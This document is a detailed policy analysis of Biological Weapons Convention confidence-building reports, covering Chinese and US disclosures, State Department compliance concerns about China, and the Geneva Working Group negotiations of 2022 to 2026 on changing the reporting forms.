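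Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation under Article VI. Its draft resolution needed nine votes, but on 2 November 2022 only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The United States told the Convention's members in 2023 that it considered the consultation "completed and closed" and would not engage further on the matter.

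Both sides still raise the subject. Russia has proposed changing the CBM forms to cover military biomedical work abroad, one of the few concrete proposals on the forms that CBW Events (2025) records. In the United States, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Battle Rattle* (2025) still lists false claims about laboratories in and around Ukraine among the problems the Pentagon has faced. In January 2026 the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, described Russian state media as "ecstatic" about a Trump administration decision that affected Ukraine, and defended the foreign help Ukraine has received to make its laboratories safer.

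## What China discloses, and what the United States says is missing

China has submitted a return every year since 1989 but does not appear to have made any of them public. Outsiders know what the returns contain mainly from China, which lists the subjects they cover, and from the United States, which lists what it thinks they leave out. Both governments have a stake in how the returns are judged.

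### What is known about the Chinese returns

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the returns "mainly include" outbreaks, laboratories at the highest biosafety level, legislation, biodefence research, publications and vaccine plants. These subjects match Forms A, B, C, E and G. The list includes nothing from Form F, which covers past programmes and is central to the American complaint. The omission may not be significant, because the list ends in "etc." and China says it never had biological weapons. But Form F also covers past defensive programmes.

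China submitted its first return in 1989 and reported every year through 2021, according to a table published by the BWC Implementation Support Unit. The US State Department confirms that China also reported in 2022, 2023 and 2024. One ministry page also dates the first return to 1989, but the ministry's *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025) gives 1988. That date may refer to the same return, since a return submitted in 1989 covers the events of 1988. The United States began reporting two years earlier than China, but only 19 countries reported in 1989, so China was still an early participant.

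China probably writes its returns in Chinese. It submitted five from 2017 to 2021, and only four or five of the 437 returns from all countries in that period were in Chinese.

Some of what the forms should contain is public knowledge. Form A, part 1, should name the maximum-containment laboratories at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute. Form G should name the vaccine plants of state-owned Sinopharm and of Sinovac, a private company.

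China's entries on Form B are harder to guess. In the summer of 2019, a factory in Lanzhou that made animal vaccines used expired disinfectant and released brucella bacteria in its exhaust, infecting more than 10,000 people. The outbreak plainly departed from the normal pattern, and local health officials published the numbers, so China had little to lose by declaring it. The first reported cases of Covid, in December 2019, belong in the return for the same year. A foreign official could learn a good deal about how China fills in the forms by checking whether it mentioned either event. The Lanzhou factory would not appear on Form G, which covers only vaccines for humans.

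### China's view of the reports

In a working paper for the Seventh Review Conference, China (2011) described confidence-building measures as politically binding and as an important way for countries to show compliance while the Convention has no monitoring system. It considered low participation the most pressing problem and supported seminars and training for countries that found the forms difficult. It also recommended translating returns into all six UN languages, which would have let many more governments read China's returns.

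China was more cautious about changing the questions on the forms. It would agree to "appropriate improvements" if they took account of each country's circumstances and its ability to accept them. Its two examples, more publicity for biosafety laws and for national contact points, would not reveal anything about a laboratory. Changes need consensus, so in practice this condition lets any government refuse a question it dislikes.

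The paper also said that a government with a question about another's return should raise it in bilateral talks under Article V, and that a government that has found a violation should complain to the Security Council.

China prefers a binding verification system to better reporting forms. It issued a white paper on arms control on 27 November 2025, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In its account of the Convention, updated in spring 2026, the ministry still calls a verification mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance and build trust.

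By July 2025, China had received more than 726 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the ministry. This is fair evidence that China accepts inspectors when a treaty provides for them. But most were routine visits to sites China had declared, and the American complaint about biology concerns undeclared work.

### How the State Department grades other countries

American law requires the president to report to Congress by 15 April each year on how the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control agreements, according to PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress* (2026), an unofficial copy of the statute. Returns are due in Geneva on the same date.

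The latest edition of the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) covers 2024. The department draws on secret intelligence as well as public sources, and the Director of National Intelligence has to agree to the text.

The department uses two grades for binding treaties. A "violation" means the United States has determined that a country broke an obligation. A "compliance concern" means it has reason to think a country may have done so, but the facts or the law are too uncertain for a decision. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, it finds Russia and North Korea in violation and has concerns about Iran and China. The United States has therefore not publicly found that China has broken the Convention, although the report's classified annexes may go further.

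The department is concerned that China's recent military research on toxins may breach Article I, and that China may not have destroyed or converted an old weapons programme, as Article II requires. It also complains that China's returns omit both the research and the old programme, but it makes no formal finding about the omissions. An incomplete return would breach a political commitment, not the treaty.

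### The alleged weapons programme

The United States assesses that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s. The programme reportedly made weapons from ricin, botulinum toxins and the bacteria that cause anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia. The Washington Times (2022), reporting on that year's edition of the US assessment, gave 1987 as the end date.

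In 2025 the State Department also named two places where it thinks China produced the weapons: Beijing and Lingbao, a city in Henan province. The China entries in the 2023 and 2024 editions do not mention either site. The department bases the claim on "historical information" and dates the production to before 1972.

China joined the Convention only in November 1984, so production before 1972 did not violate it. (The department writes that China signed in 1972, but it was the rival government in Taiwan that signed that year.) Offensive work between 1985 and 1987 would have violated Article I, so the department's dates imply a violation. Yet the department reports only that it lacks the information to decide whether China eliminated the programme. China says it never had biological weapons, but to satisfy the department it would have to prove that it destroyed them.

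According to the U.S. State Department, China has never declared an offensive programme on Form F. The 2023 edition of the department's report added that China had never acknowledged one in public or through diplomatic channels (U.S. State Department, 2023). This is consistent with the Chinese Foreign Ministry's blanket denial in 2003. Form F cannot show who is right, because China would leave it blank whether it never had a programme or was hiding one.

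There is little public evidence on the question. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir that Soviet intelligence had traced two outbreaks of haemorrhagic fever in western China to an accident at a weapons plant. His account is second-hand, and nobody has publicly confirmed it.

### Toxin research in military laboratories

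The department says it has raised questions about China's compliance since 1993. The unclassified report has recently become more detailed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) lists the biological profiles of countries other than Russia as new that year.

The wording on China has changed in almost every edition since. The wording for the first three years in the table comes from articles in The Washington Times (2020, 2021, 2022).

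| Edition | How the department described China's current work | Other points |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Activities with potential military applications | New details of concerns going back "many years" |
| 2021 | The same, without the word "potential" | China missed a meeting in 2020 |
| 2022 | "Activities with dual-use applications" | Offensive work until 1987; no meeting for a second year |
| 2023 | "Biological activities with potential BW applications" | Military research on marine and animal toxins missing from the returns |
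| 2024 | The same, "including possible development of toxins for military purposes" | Talks in Washington in November 2023 |
| 2025 | "Research of toxins for potential military purposes" | Beijing and Lingbao named; a judgement about AI |

The Washington Times took the removal of the word "potential" in 2021 as a sign of new intelligence, possibly from a Chinese military doctor who had defected to Europe. That may be right, but the word returned two years later, so its removal is weak evidence of what American analysts knew.

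The change between 2024 and 2025 matters more, because Article I bans development but not research. In 2024 the U.S. State Department wrote of "possible development" of toxins, while its main finding in 2025 mentioned only research. The department also wrote in 2025 that China "previously engaged" in this work, whereas in earlier editions it wrote that China "continued" to engage in it. But it hasn't concluded that the work stopped. Later in the same 2025 entry, it writes that Chinese military medical institutions conducted toxin research and development in 2024.

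Marine toxins include saxitoxin, which builds up in shellfish, and tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish. There are good peaceful reasons to study them, since people die from eating contaminated seafood and a cone snail toxin led to a painkiller. They also have a history as weapons. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin after President Nixon ordered such stocks destroyed. The 2023 edition of the American government's compliance report mentioned China's marine toxin research, although The Washington Times (2024) reported that the government first raised it in 2024.

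Whether China should have declared the research depends on its purpose, which the department does not give. Form A, part 2, covers biodefence research, including toxinology, the study of toxins. China should therefore declare a project to protect sailors from a toxin attack, but probably need not declare one to find a painkiller, even in a military hospital. The United States could make a similar argument about the malaria research its armed forces do abroad.

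The department has also become less specific about who did the research. In 2023 and 2024 it complained that the returns left out toxin research at People's Liberation Army institutions. In 2025 it referred only to "Chinese institutions", which could include civilian universities. The biodefence form covers a civilian laboratory only if its work is part of the national biodefence programme, so the broader wording makes the complaint harder to assess.

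### The judgement about AI

The State Department wrote in 2025 that China "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI and machine learning tools to advance work related to biological weapons. It also judged that China probably cannot make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation.

The department's judgement is about capability. It does not say that China has used AI in this way, and it names no model, laboratory or project. The Washington Times (2025) nevertheless reported that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort".

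The judgement appears under the heading "conduct giving rise to compliance concerns", although it describes no conduct. The department says elsewhere in the report that it makes no findings that are only about possible future compliance. Many countries with good biologists and internet access could use public AI tools for weapons research, so the judgement does little to distinguish China from other countries. The department does not mention AI when it lists what is missing from the Chinese returns.

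### The missing 2026 edition

By early December 2026, nearly eight months after the legal deadline, the State Department did not appear to have published a 2026 edition of the report. The full report has been late before. *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020) described a summary issued on 15 April 2020, and the complete unclassified version followed in June. Until a new edition appears, the April 2025 judgements are the latest public ones, and nobody outside the government can tell whether the department has kept the charge about toxins or the sentence about AI.

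An amendment proposed in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require an assessment of how China uses biotechnology to modernise its armed forces. The assessment would cover gene editing, synthetic biology, bioinformatics and China's potential to develop biological weapons. It could give Congress more information about Chinese research than the compliance report does, but having the potential to develop weapons does not breach the Convention.

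### How much evidence the department offers

In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, the Federation of American Scientists criticized the 2020 edition for offering "little evidence". The criticism was mostly about nuclear treaties, but it also applies to the biological entry on China. In the 2025 edition, that entry is less than two pages long and identifies no current laboratory, experiment or scientific paper.

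The department can reasonably reply that explaining how it knew about a secret project could let China identify its source. This argument is less convincing for research that Chinese scientists have published in journals. The department could cite the papers it finds concerning without exposing a source, although doing so would show China which topics American analysts follow.

Some American accusations about biological weapons have been right and others wrong. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Convention in January 1984, and President Yeltsin confirmed in 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, but Iraq had none, and the main source had made them up. An unsupported American assessment is therefore a reason to look further into a country's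 work, but it isn't proof.

The State Department has also avoided making a harsher charge against China when one would have been popular in the United States. In the 2023 edition, it wrote that it saw no connection between the origins of Covid and China's compliance with the Convention, and that intelligence agencies judged that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon. The China entries in the next two editions do not discuss the subject.

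### China's denials and counter-charges

China says it has always met its obligations under the Convention. Its officials tend to reject the American report as a whole rather than answer it point by point. The Foreign Ministry quickly dismissed the 2020 summary, according to The Dispatch's *State Department Report Highlights World's Deadliest Weapons*. Kimball records a reply from the spokesman Zhao Lijian about the nuclear test ban. The most prominent charge that year was that China might have carried out small nuclear tests.

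China makes its own accusations against the United States. In 1952, during the Korean War, it accused American forces of dropping insects infected with plague and other diseases. The United States denied it, and according to Soviet documents that came to light in 1998, the evidence was fabricated, but China has not withdrawn the charge. More recently, Chinese officials have called for an international investigation of Fort Detrick and of American-supported laboratories abroad, and they blame the United States for blocking a verification system. In October 2021, China and Russia issued their first joint statement on strengthening the Convention. China's Foreign Ministry presents the statement as a defence of multilateralism.

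The complaint about verification has some merit, because the United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001, and an inspection system might have resolved some of these doubts. But the counter-charges don't explain what Chinese military laboratories were doing with marine toxins. Either country could have left something out of its returns, regardless of what the other has done.

### The meetings that China cancelled

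For several years, American and Chinese officials met to discuss these concerns. The 2020 meeting was planned as a video call because of the pandemic. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Chinese officials did not appear, citing unspecified technical problems, and called it the first refusal in four years, but the State Department described the meeting as "postponed". In 2021 the department tried to arrange another meeting, and the two sides agreed on a date in early 2022, but China cancelled again.

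A technical fault that stops one video call doesn't explain two years without a meeting. The cancellations also seem inconsistent with China's position in 2011 that governments should settle questions about returns in bilateral talks. China might answer that these were not formal Article V consultations, or that talks were pointless while relations were so poor, but neither reason would have prevented it from replying in writing.

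Contacts resumed at the end of 2022, when American diplomats spoke to the Chinese delegation during the Ninth Review Conference. They found it receptive to ideas for strengthening the Convention but unwilling to discuss China's own biological activities. In November 2023, officials from the two countries met in Washington for wider arms control talks that covered compliance, according to the State Department. The Americans also complained about false claims about American laboratories abroad. The department does not record what China said about toxins.

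The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* notes that those talks did not continue. In July 2024 China suspended arms control discussions in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. The State Department's 2025 report lists no bilateral meeting on biology during 2024. Its only specific example of diplomacy that year is a November speech to members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also covers toxins. In the speech, the United States criticised China's interest in toxins and in weapons based on pharmaceuticals.

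In February 2026 an American delegation planned to meet Chinese officials in Geneva to discuss nuclear rather than biological weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026).

Unofficial talks have gone better. The same month, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association issued a joint statement reporting significant agreement on the biological risks facing both countries (NTI and CACDA, 2026). The first priority they listed was stopping people outside government from misusing biotechnology. This is probably the easiest subject for the two countries to agree on, since neither has to answer questions about its own military laboratories.

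### Why outsiders cannot settle the dispute

Suppose a journalist wants to check the American claim about marine toxins. She would have to establish four things:

1. Chinese military institutes did the research.
2. China's returns do not mention it.
3. The research was part of a biodefence programme, so China should have declared it.
4. The research had a hostile purpose, or the institute made more toxin than any peaceful purpose could justify.

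She can make progress on the first point by searching scientific journals for authors with military addresses. She can't check the second because she can't read the returns. The State Department can read them, but under rules that members agreed in 2006, a government must not pass on another country's return without that country's express permission. American officials may therefore describe what they think is missing, but they can't publish the Chinese forms as evidence.

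Any government that belongs to the Convention can check the American description by looking for marine toxins in the Chinese returns, if it has someone who reads Chinese. A government friendly to China would have a good reason to speak up if the description were false. China could settle this point by publishing the relevant pages. Its failure to do so is only mild evidence that the description is accurate, since most governments restrict their returns, some out of habit.

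Publishing the returns would not settle the other points. If they did not mention marine toxins, China could still say the research was ordinary medicine, and even if they did, a short entry would not show how much toxin the institute had made or what its sponsors wanted. Finding out would require seeing the laboratory's records or visiting it, and the Convention gives nobody the right to do either.

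### The two countries' returns compared

The American column describes the public version. Most of the Chinese column depends on the Foreign Ministry's one-sentence list and the State Department's complaints.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Every year since 1987 | Every year since 1989 |
| Who can read it | Anyone, since 2010; also a restricted version in at least one year | Apparently only governments that belong to the Convention |
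| Language | English | Probably Chinese |
| Form A, part 1: laboratories | Covers maximum-containment sites, all publicly known | Covers laboratories at the highest level, according to the ministry; details unknown |
| Form A, part 2: biodefence | Covers military and civilian programmes; left out three secret projects before 2001 | Covers biodefence research, according to the ministry; leaves out marine toxin research, according to the State Department; budget, sites and contractors unknown |
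| Form B: outbreaks | Open to public checking against news and health reports | Covers outbreaks, according to the ministry; which ones is unknown |
| Form C: publication | Gives the 1985 policy on open publication of basic research | Covers research publications, according to the ministry; stated policy unknown |
| Form E: legislation | Covers laws that anyone can look up | Covers legislation, according to the ministry; whether it mentions the military's separate rules is unknown |
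| Form F: past programmes | Covers the offensive programme that ended in 1969 | Declares no offensive programme, according to the State Department; whether it declares past defensive work is unknown |
| Form G: vaccine plants | Covers plants making vaccines licensed for human use | Covers vaccine plants, according to the ministry; which ones is unknown |
| AI-related biological research | No question on the forms; how often the free text mentions it is unknown | No question on the forms; whether the free text mentions it is unknown |

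## The Geneva talks on changing the reports, 2022 to 2026

The American complaint about Chinese toxin research and the Russian and Chinese complaint about American-supported laboratories abroad both concern work that the current reporting forms cover poorly. Only a Review Conference can change the forms. Since 2023, governments have held the preparatory debate in a Working Group open to every member of the Convention. In August 2026 the group provisionally agreed on a text about confidence-building measures (CBMs). The text encourages governments to consider changes to the forms but does not make any. In the version they debated that month, a decision was expected in 2032.

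### The Working Group and the consensus rule

The Ninth Review Conference set up the group in December 2022. Its task, as the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recalls, comes from a decision to improve the Convention "in all its aspects". The conference gave it seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance in peaceful biology
- scientific and technological developments
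- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- help for a country exposed to danger by a violation
- organisation, institutions and money

The group also has to design two permanent bodies, one to advise members on science and the other to channel help to poorer countries. It had 60 working days over four years to do all this.

The group works by consensus, so a text passes only if no delegation objects. In 2024, many members wanted a special conference the following year to create the two new bodies early. Near the end of the December session, Russia presented an interpretation of the mandate that ruled this out, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Thirty-nine countries, including the United States, signed a paper with their own interpretation, but the conference did not happen.

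Because decisions require consensus, delegations can also link one topic to another. Several that care mostly about aid refuse to accept a paragraph on verification until they get what they want on aid. Agreement on the CBM text therefore depends on disputes unrelated to the reporting forms.

### What the United States proposed in 2023

The fullest American statement in these talks is *U.S. Approach to the Working Group*, which the Biden administration submitted in December 2023. It separates transparency from verification. Verification measures should supply specific information that lets others judge, with a significant level of confidence, whether a country is complying. Transparency measures, including the CBMs, only have to reduce suspicion and help cooperation.

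The United States asked the group to consider turning some or all of the CBM topics into annual declarations that would be legally binding on every member, because many countries report irregularly or not at all. But it added that no government should have to disclose national security or confidential business information, or take on an undue burden. Those exceptions could cover most of what other governments want to know. They would probably have covered the three secret biodefence projects that the *New York Times* revealed in 2001.

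The United States rejected routine inspections, meaning periodic visits to facilities that countries have declared or that inspectors select in some other way. It gave four reasons:

1. Tens of thousands of facilities around the world have relevant equipment, pathogens or production capacity, and the number is growing.
2. An inspectorate could visit very few of them each year.
3. Inspectors would struggle to judge what they saw, because the same organisms and equipment serve peaceful and hostile purposes.
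4. A government could simply not declare its weapons site, which might be a small and ordinary-looking building.

Instead of routine visits, the paper suggested a "toolbox" for cases where one country has a specific concern about another and credible evidence to support it. The tools might include investigations of alleged attacks and a procedure for questions about a particular facility. The United States also wanted protection against "unfounded, abusive investigation requests". Fifteen months earlier, it had attended a formal consultative meeting on Russia's allegations about laboratories in Ukraine.

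The objection about undeclared sites is the hardest to answer. The Soviet Union ran much of its weapons programme through nominally civilian institutes, and a routine visit to some other laboratory would not have found it. The objection that inspectors could visit only a fraction of sites is weaker. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention also see only a fraction of the world's relevant plants in a year, but the possibility of a visit gives companies a reason to keep accurate records.

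### China's case for a verification body

China wants the kind of system that the United States ruled out, because it sees verification as the best way to build trust.

There is a good argument for this. A return that nobody is allowed to check is useful mainly to readers who already trust the country that wrote it. An inspectorate with legal powers could ask follow-up questions and visit sites, under rules that applied to every country. The American toolbox would be used only when one country accused another, and countries with large intelligence services would be best able to make accusations.

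The dispute over marine toxins shows the limits of both approaches. If China's returns leave out the military toxin research, as the State Department says, routine visits to declared sites would probably miss it too. A visit on request might find it, but only if China had to let the visitors in. The United States left the details of any such procedure to later talks. China's preference for a binding system also places no obligations on it while no such system exists.

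### Whether either government has moved

China has not visibly moved. Its Foreign Ministry still put verification first in spring 2026.

The American position on legal commitments has hardened. The 2023 paper called for effective measures, "including possibly legally-binding measures", close to the language all members had accepted in 2022. In February 2026 the United States tried to limit future talks on verification to Article I, which bans the weapons, and Article II, which requires members to destroy old stocks. CBW Events reports that many delegations resisted. Some wanted verification to cover the promise of peaceful cooperation as well, and others pointed out that other articles also contain bans, such as the ban on helping another country get the weapons.

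On 17 August 2026 an American delegate said that the "legally binding aspect" of the draft paragraph on verification was a particular concern, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. The delegation asked to delete bracketed words in the middle of the paragraph. It apparently wanted to remove the phrase "including possible legally-binding measures", although the United States had used almost the same phrase less than three years earlier. Canada offered to keep the phrase as a compromise, while Russia said that a verification mechanism could only be legally binding.

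The United States has still shown interest in verification. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the country would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system. On 21 August 2026, nobody objected to Dutch wording on what the future talks should examine. According to the UN transcript of that morning, the wording has three paragraphs modelled on Article I, covering prohibited activities, agents and toxins and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. The members still disagree about whether the result of the talks would be binding.

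### The proposals to change the forms

Most of the ideas about the reports are older than the Working Group.

| Proposal | Who made or supported it | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Declare military biological laboratories abroad | Russia | Would add overseas military work to the CBMs |
| Make annual declarations compulsory | United States in 2023; several delegations in August 2025 | Would give some or all of the present topics legal force |
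| Clarify and fill gaps in the present forms | Various governments, 2017 to 2020 | Would clarify or extend Forms A, E and G |
| Publish more returns | Several delegations in August 2025 | Would change who can read the forms, not what they ask |
| Track mirror biology | Raised at a side event in August 2026 | Possibly a new question or form |

Russia's proposal would mainly affect the United States, and Russia would probably have much less to declare. The proposal would close a gap, because a government can now leave out an overseas military laboratory by saying its work is not biodefence. But it would also give official standing to a subject Russia has used to make unsupported accusations about Ukraine.

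Mirror biology is the attempt to build molecules, and perhaps one day organisms, that are mirror images of those in known life. Some scientists fear that a mirror bacterium could evade immune systems. Panama, Peru and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security organised the side event, and UNODA's programme mentions CBMs as one possible way to follow such work. This is far from a draft form, but it shows members considering using the CBMs to report a technology rather than a type of building.

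Other critics think the Convention's focus is too narrow. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel. Form G would be an obvious form to expand, since it leaves out facilities like the animal vaccine factory in Lanzhou.

Several Western and Latin American delegations also want to encourage voluntary measures outside the forms. One example is peer review, in which a country invites foreign experts to examine how it carries out the Convention. The experts can ask questions, unlike someone reading a form, but the host country chooses what they see.

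### Why delegations argued over a list

In February 2026 delegates could not agree even on whether a report should list the proposals that governments had made. CBW Events reports that there had already been strong opposition to listing proposals for voluntary transparency measures. Some delegations held that the text should list proposals in both areas or in neither.

A place on the list would help a proposal survive, because governments could cite it at the next Review Conference as something that all members had agreed to discuss. Russia wanted that status for its proposal on overseas laboratories but not for the transparency exercises that France and others favoured. In August it offered to drop a separate paragraph on its own and other members' CBM initiatives if the references to other countries' transparency initiatives were also dropped.

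### The draft text from August 2025 to February 2026

The Chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, circulated a first "rolling text" on 28 July 2025. When delegates reached CBMs at the sixth session in mid-August, they mostly restated old positions on whether reporting was voluntary. According to CBW Events, some supported ending the argument by making the reports mandatory.

The seventh session, in December 2025, was supposed to adopt the final report, but delegates spent it reading through a 29-page draft. After three days they were near the bottom of page 9, according to CBW Events' *'Slow, slow, park, park, slow'* (2025). A day later they had reached page 15, according to CBW Events' *A visit from the High Representative and a modest change of pace* (2025). The session closed without a report, and the Chair called another session for February.

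In February 2026 the Chair proposed a single paragraph to replace the two on improving CBMs, and asked a Swiss and a Peruvian diplomat to find a compromise. They spoke to delegations and then asked for more time. Delegates did not agree on the paragraph, but the share of the whole draft that they had agreed at least informally rose that week from about 60 to 75 per cent.

The drafts use colours to show how close each passage is to agreement. Governments have agreed green text in a formal meeting and yellow text in informal consultations. Text without a colour is still open, and square brackets mark proposed wording that not everyone has accepted. Even green text is provisional, because if the report as a whole fails, no government has to stand by any part of it.

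### The CBM paragraph in August 2026

When the ninth session opened on 17 August, the CBM paragraph was number 14 in the draft. Its opening, which was already green, encouraged members to "consider further possible revisions" to the measures. The United Nations transcript shows what members disagreed about in the rest of the paragraph.

| Subject | Wording in dispute | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| New forms | "develop" or "consider developing" | Russia and Cuba preferred "develop"; the United States, Australia, France and Japan preferred "consider developing" |
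| Proposals already made | Discussions "will" or "could" take them into account | Russia insisted on "will"; the United States, Australia, Canada and Japan wanted "could" |
| The next Review Conference but one | Prepare proposals for its "consideration", or for its "consideration and approval" | The United States, Australia and the United Arab Emirates wanted to drop "approval" |
| Other measures | A last sentence encouraging "additional voluntary transparency measures, including transparency exercises" | France, Germany, Australia and Peru wanted to keep it; Russia and Iran wanted to delete it |

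Britain suggested a neater opening, under which members would consider "simplifying, expanding or deleting existing forms and developing additional CBM forms". Members would then not have to choose between "develop" and "consider developing", because "consider" would apply to all of these changes.

The choice between "will" and "could" was more serious. Russia wanted a guarantee that members would discuss the existing proposals, including its own. India then pointed out that the sentence seemed to exclude any later proposals. The United States responded by suggesting that members prepare "possible revisions to CBMs" for the conference, instead of the existing proposals. Russia refused because this would remove the guarantee. It said that without one, it would rather return to the earlier paragraph that covered all the initiatives.

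The United States therefore accepted that the forms might change but resisted any promise about how, presumably because it did not want to commit itself to a debate on its overseas laboratories. China did not speak in the plenary debate on the paragraph, which was consistent with its caution about new questions in 2011. It also had little need to speak, because Russia was defending existing proposals and several countries were making sure that nothing became compulsory.

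The Chair moved the dispute to a small group under Peru. By Thursday the group reported "slight progress", and CBW Events' *Some progress in clusters* (2026) says it had difficulty balancing new CBM proposals against other transparency measures. On Friday morning Peru presented a compromise in three parts. The first kept the agreed opening and added a reference to one CBM proposal, the second drew on the week's suggestions, and the third covered transparency measures and exercises. The United States and Iran both asked for more time.

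That afternoon Australia, too, asked for time, because its small delegation had not been able to follow every group, but it then sent word that it could accept the text. The Chair asked whether he could turn the paragraph, now number 13, green, and nobody objected. The United Nations transcript records the decision but not the paragraph's wording, which was on a screen, so it does not show whether the text used "will" or "could". The whole section on confidence-building was now green, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

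The version of the paragraph that delegates debated would not oblige a government to submit a report, publish it or answer questions about it. The United States had raised the idea of legally binding declarations, but this version only encouraged governments to think about the forms.

### The Tianjin guidelines

The United States and China clashed openly over a sentence about the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines in another part of the draft. The Guidelines are ten principles for writing codes of conduct for scientists, on topics such as training, risk assessment and the publication of results. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins center and a global network of science academies published them in 2021. China has promoted them in Geneva ever since, although one of the three sponsors, the Johns Hopkins center, is American.

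The United States once advocated endorsing the Tianjin guidelines. By December 2025 it would not endorse them on their own, according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The August 2026 draft had one sentence encouraging the voluntary use of guidelines and codes in general, and another in which members "acknowledge the development" of the Tianjin guidelines. The United States accepted the general sentence and asked to delete the one on Tianjin.

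Russia, by contrast, wanted to delete the general sentence and call the Tianjin guidelines a "model for voluntary use". China replied that it had already softened "endorse" to "acknowledge" and could go no further. It noted that only one country objected and asked why. The United States gave no reason in that exchange. Canada, an American ally, was happy with the paragraph as it stood.

India made the best argument for caution. It said that three non-governmental institutions had produced the guidelines outside the Convention and that many countries had taken no part, so the text should not suggest that members had negotiated them. India could still accept a mention, and the draft already met most of its concern by acknowledging the guidelines without adopting them. The American objection seems to have had more to do with the Chinese city in the title than with any of the ten principles,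 though the delegation may have had reasons it did not give in public. The Chair left the sentence for further talks.

If the two governments cannot agree to acknowledge a voluntary document that institutions from both countries wrote, it will be much harder for them to agree on a new form with questions about military research.

### The last session

By the end of August, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft. That figure overstates their progress, because the Chair had set aside the hardest questions. These included whether the new bodies would have to take every decision by consensus, and whether the annual meeting of members could decide anything or would have to leave all decisions to the five-yearly Review Conference. Delegates also still disagreed about sanctions, export restrictions and the legal force of verification.

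Before the August session, CBW Events named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States also caused delays during the August session. It kept the verification paragraph open, opposed the mention of Tianjin, and resisted letting donors such as the European Union pay into a fund for poorer members.

The tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with four more working days scheduled. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told delegates by video that the Convention still had no permanent body to assess science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). When he spoke, delegates had provisionally agreed on the CBM section but not on the final report.

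### What still has to happen before a form can change

On the route that delegates discussed in August, a new question could reach the forms only after these steps:

1. The Working Group adopts its final report by consensus, by 11 December 2026.
2. The annual meeting of members, on 14 to 16 December, sets the dates of the Tenth Review Conference.
3. That conference, in 2027, adopts the group's recommendations by consensus.
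4. Governments discuss the existing proposals and any new ones, and draft the forms.
5. The Eleventh Review Conference, expected in 2032, adopts the new forms by consensus.

A single government could stop the process at almost any of these points. It could also stall the process more quietly during the drafting, by insisting on a form it knew another government would refuse.

A quicker way would be for the 2027 conference to change the forms itself, as earlier conferences did in 1991 and 2011. It would not need the Working Group's permission. It could also delegate the job to an annual meeting. The Eighth Review Conference did something similar in 2016, when it could not agree on a work programme and left the next year's meeting to settle one. But Russia and others want to keep such powers with the Review Conference. The present series of annual meetings also ends in 2026, according to the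 BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), so the 2027 conference would have to create new ones.

In August the Chair suggested that the 2027 conference adopt "bridging steps" so that the new bodies could start work before 2032. His suggestion covered the scientific and cooperation bodies and the verification talks, but he did not mention the forms.

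If the Working Group fails, countries will keep exchanging the current forms each year, and the agreed CBM paragraph will lapse with the rest of the draft. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned delegates in August that the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie of CBW Events doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks, and has heard individual delegates wonder about using the 1925 Geneva Protocol as a forum instead. The Protocol bans the use of biological weapons but has no annual reports to amend.

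If the 2027 conference does not change the forms but everything else goes well, countries could submit the first reports on new forms in April 2033. By then, the questions on most of the current forms would be more than forty years old.

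## Proposals to bring AI into the Convention's work

People often confuse two ideas about AI and the Convention: using AI to read and check what countries report, and having countries report on their own AI-related biological research. A government can support either without the other. Any member could build a program to read the current returns without asking permission, but adding a question about AI would require consensus at a Review Conference.

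The two ideas also solve different problems. Suppose a state laboratory trains a model to predict which mutations help a virus escape a vaccine, and its government leaves the model out of its return because no form has a question about it. Even a very good program for reading returns would find no mention of the model. If the forms did have such a question, and the government answered it honestly, in Chinese, in a restricted return that hardly anyone opens, the information would exist and software could help people find it.

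### Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He also blamed the Covid pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas" (The Washington Times, 2025) and said many countries were still doing very risky research on biological weapons and man-made pathogens. He did not explain what information the system would use, who would run it, or what would happen if it found something suspicious.

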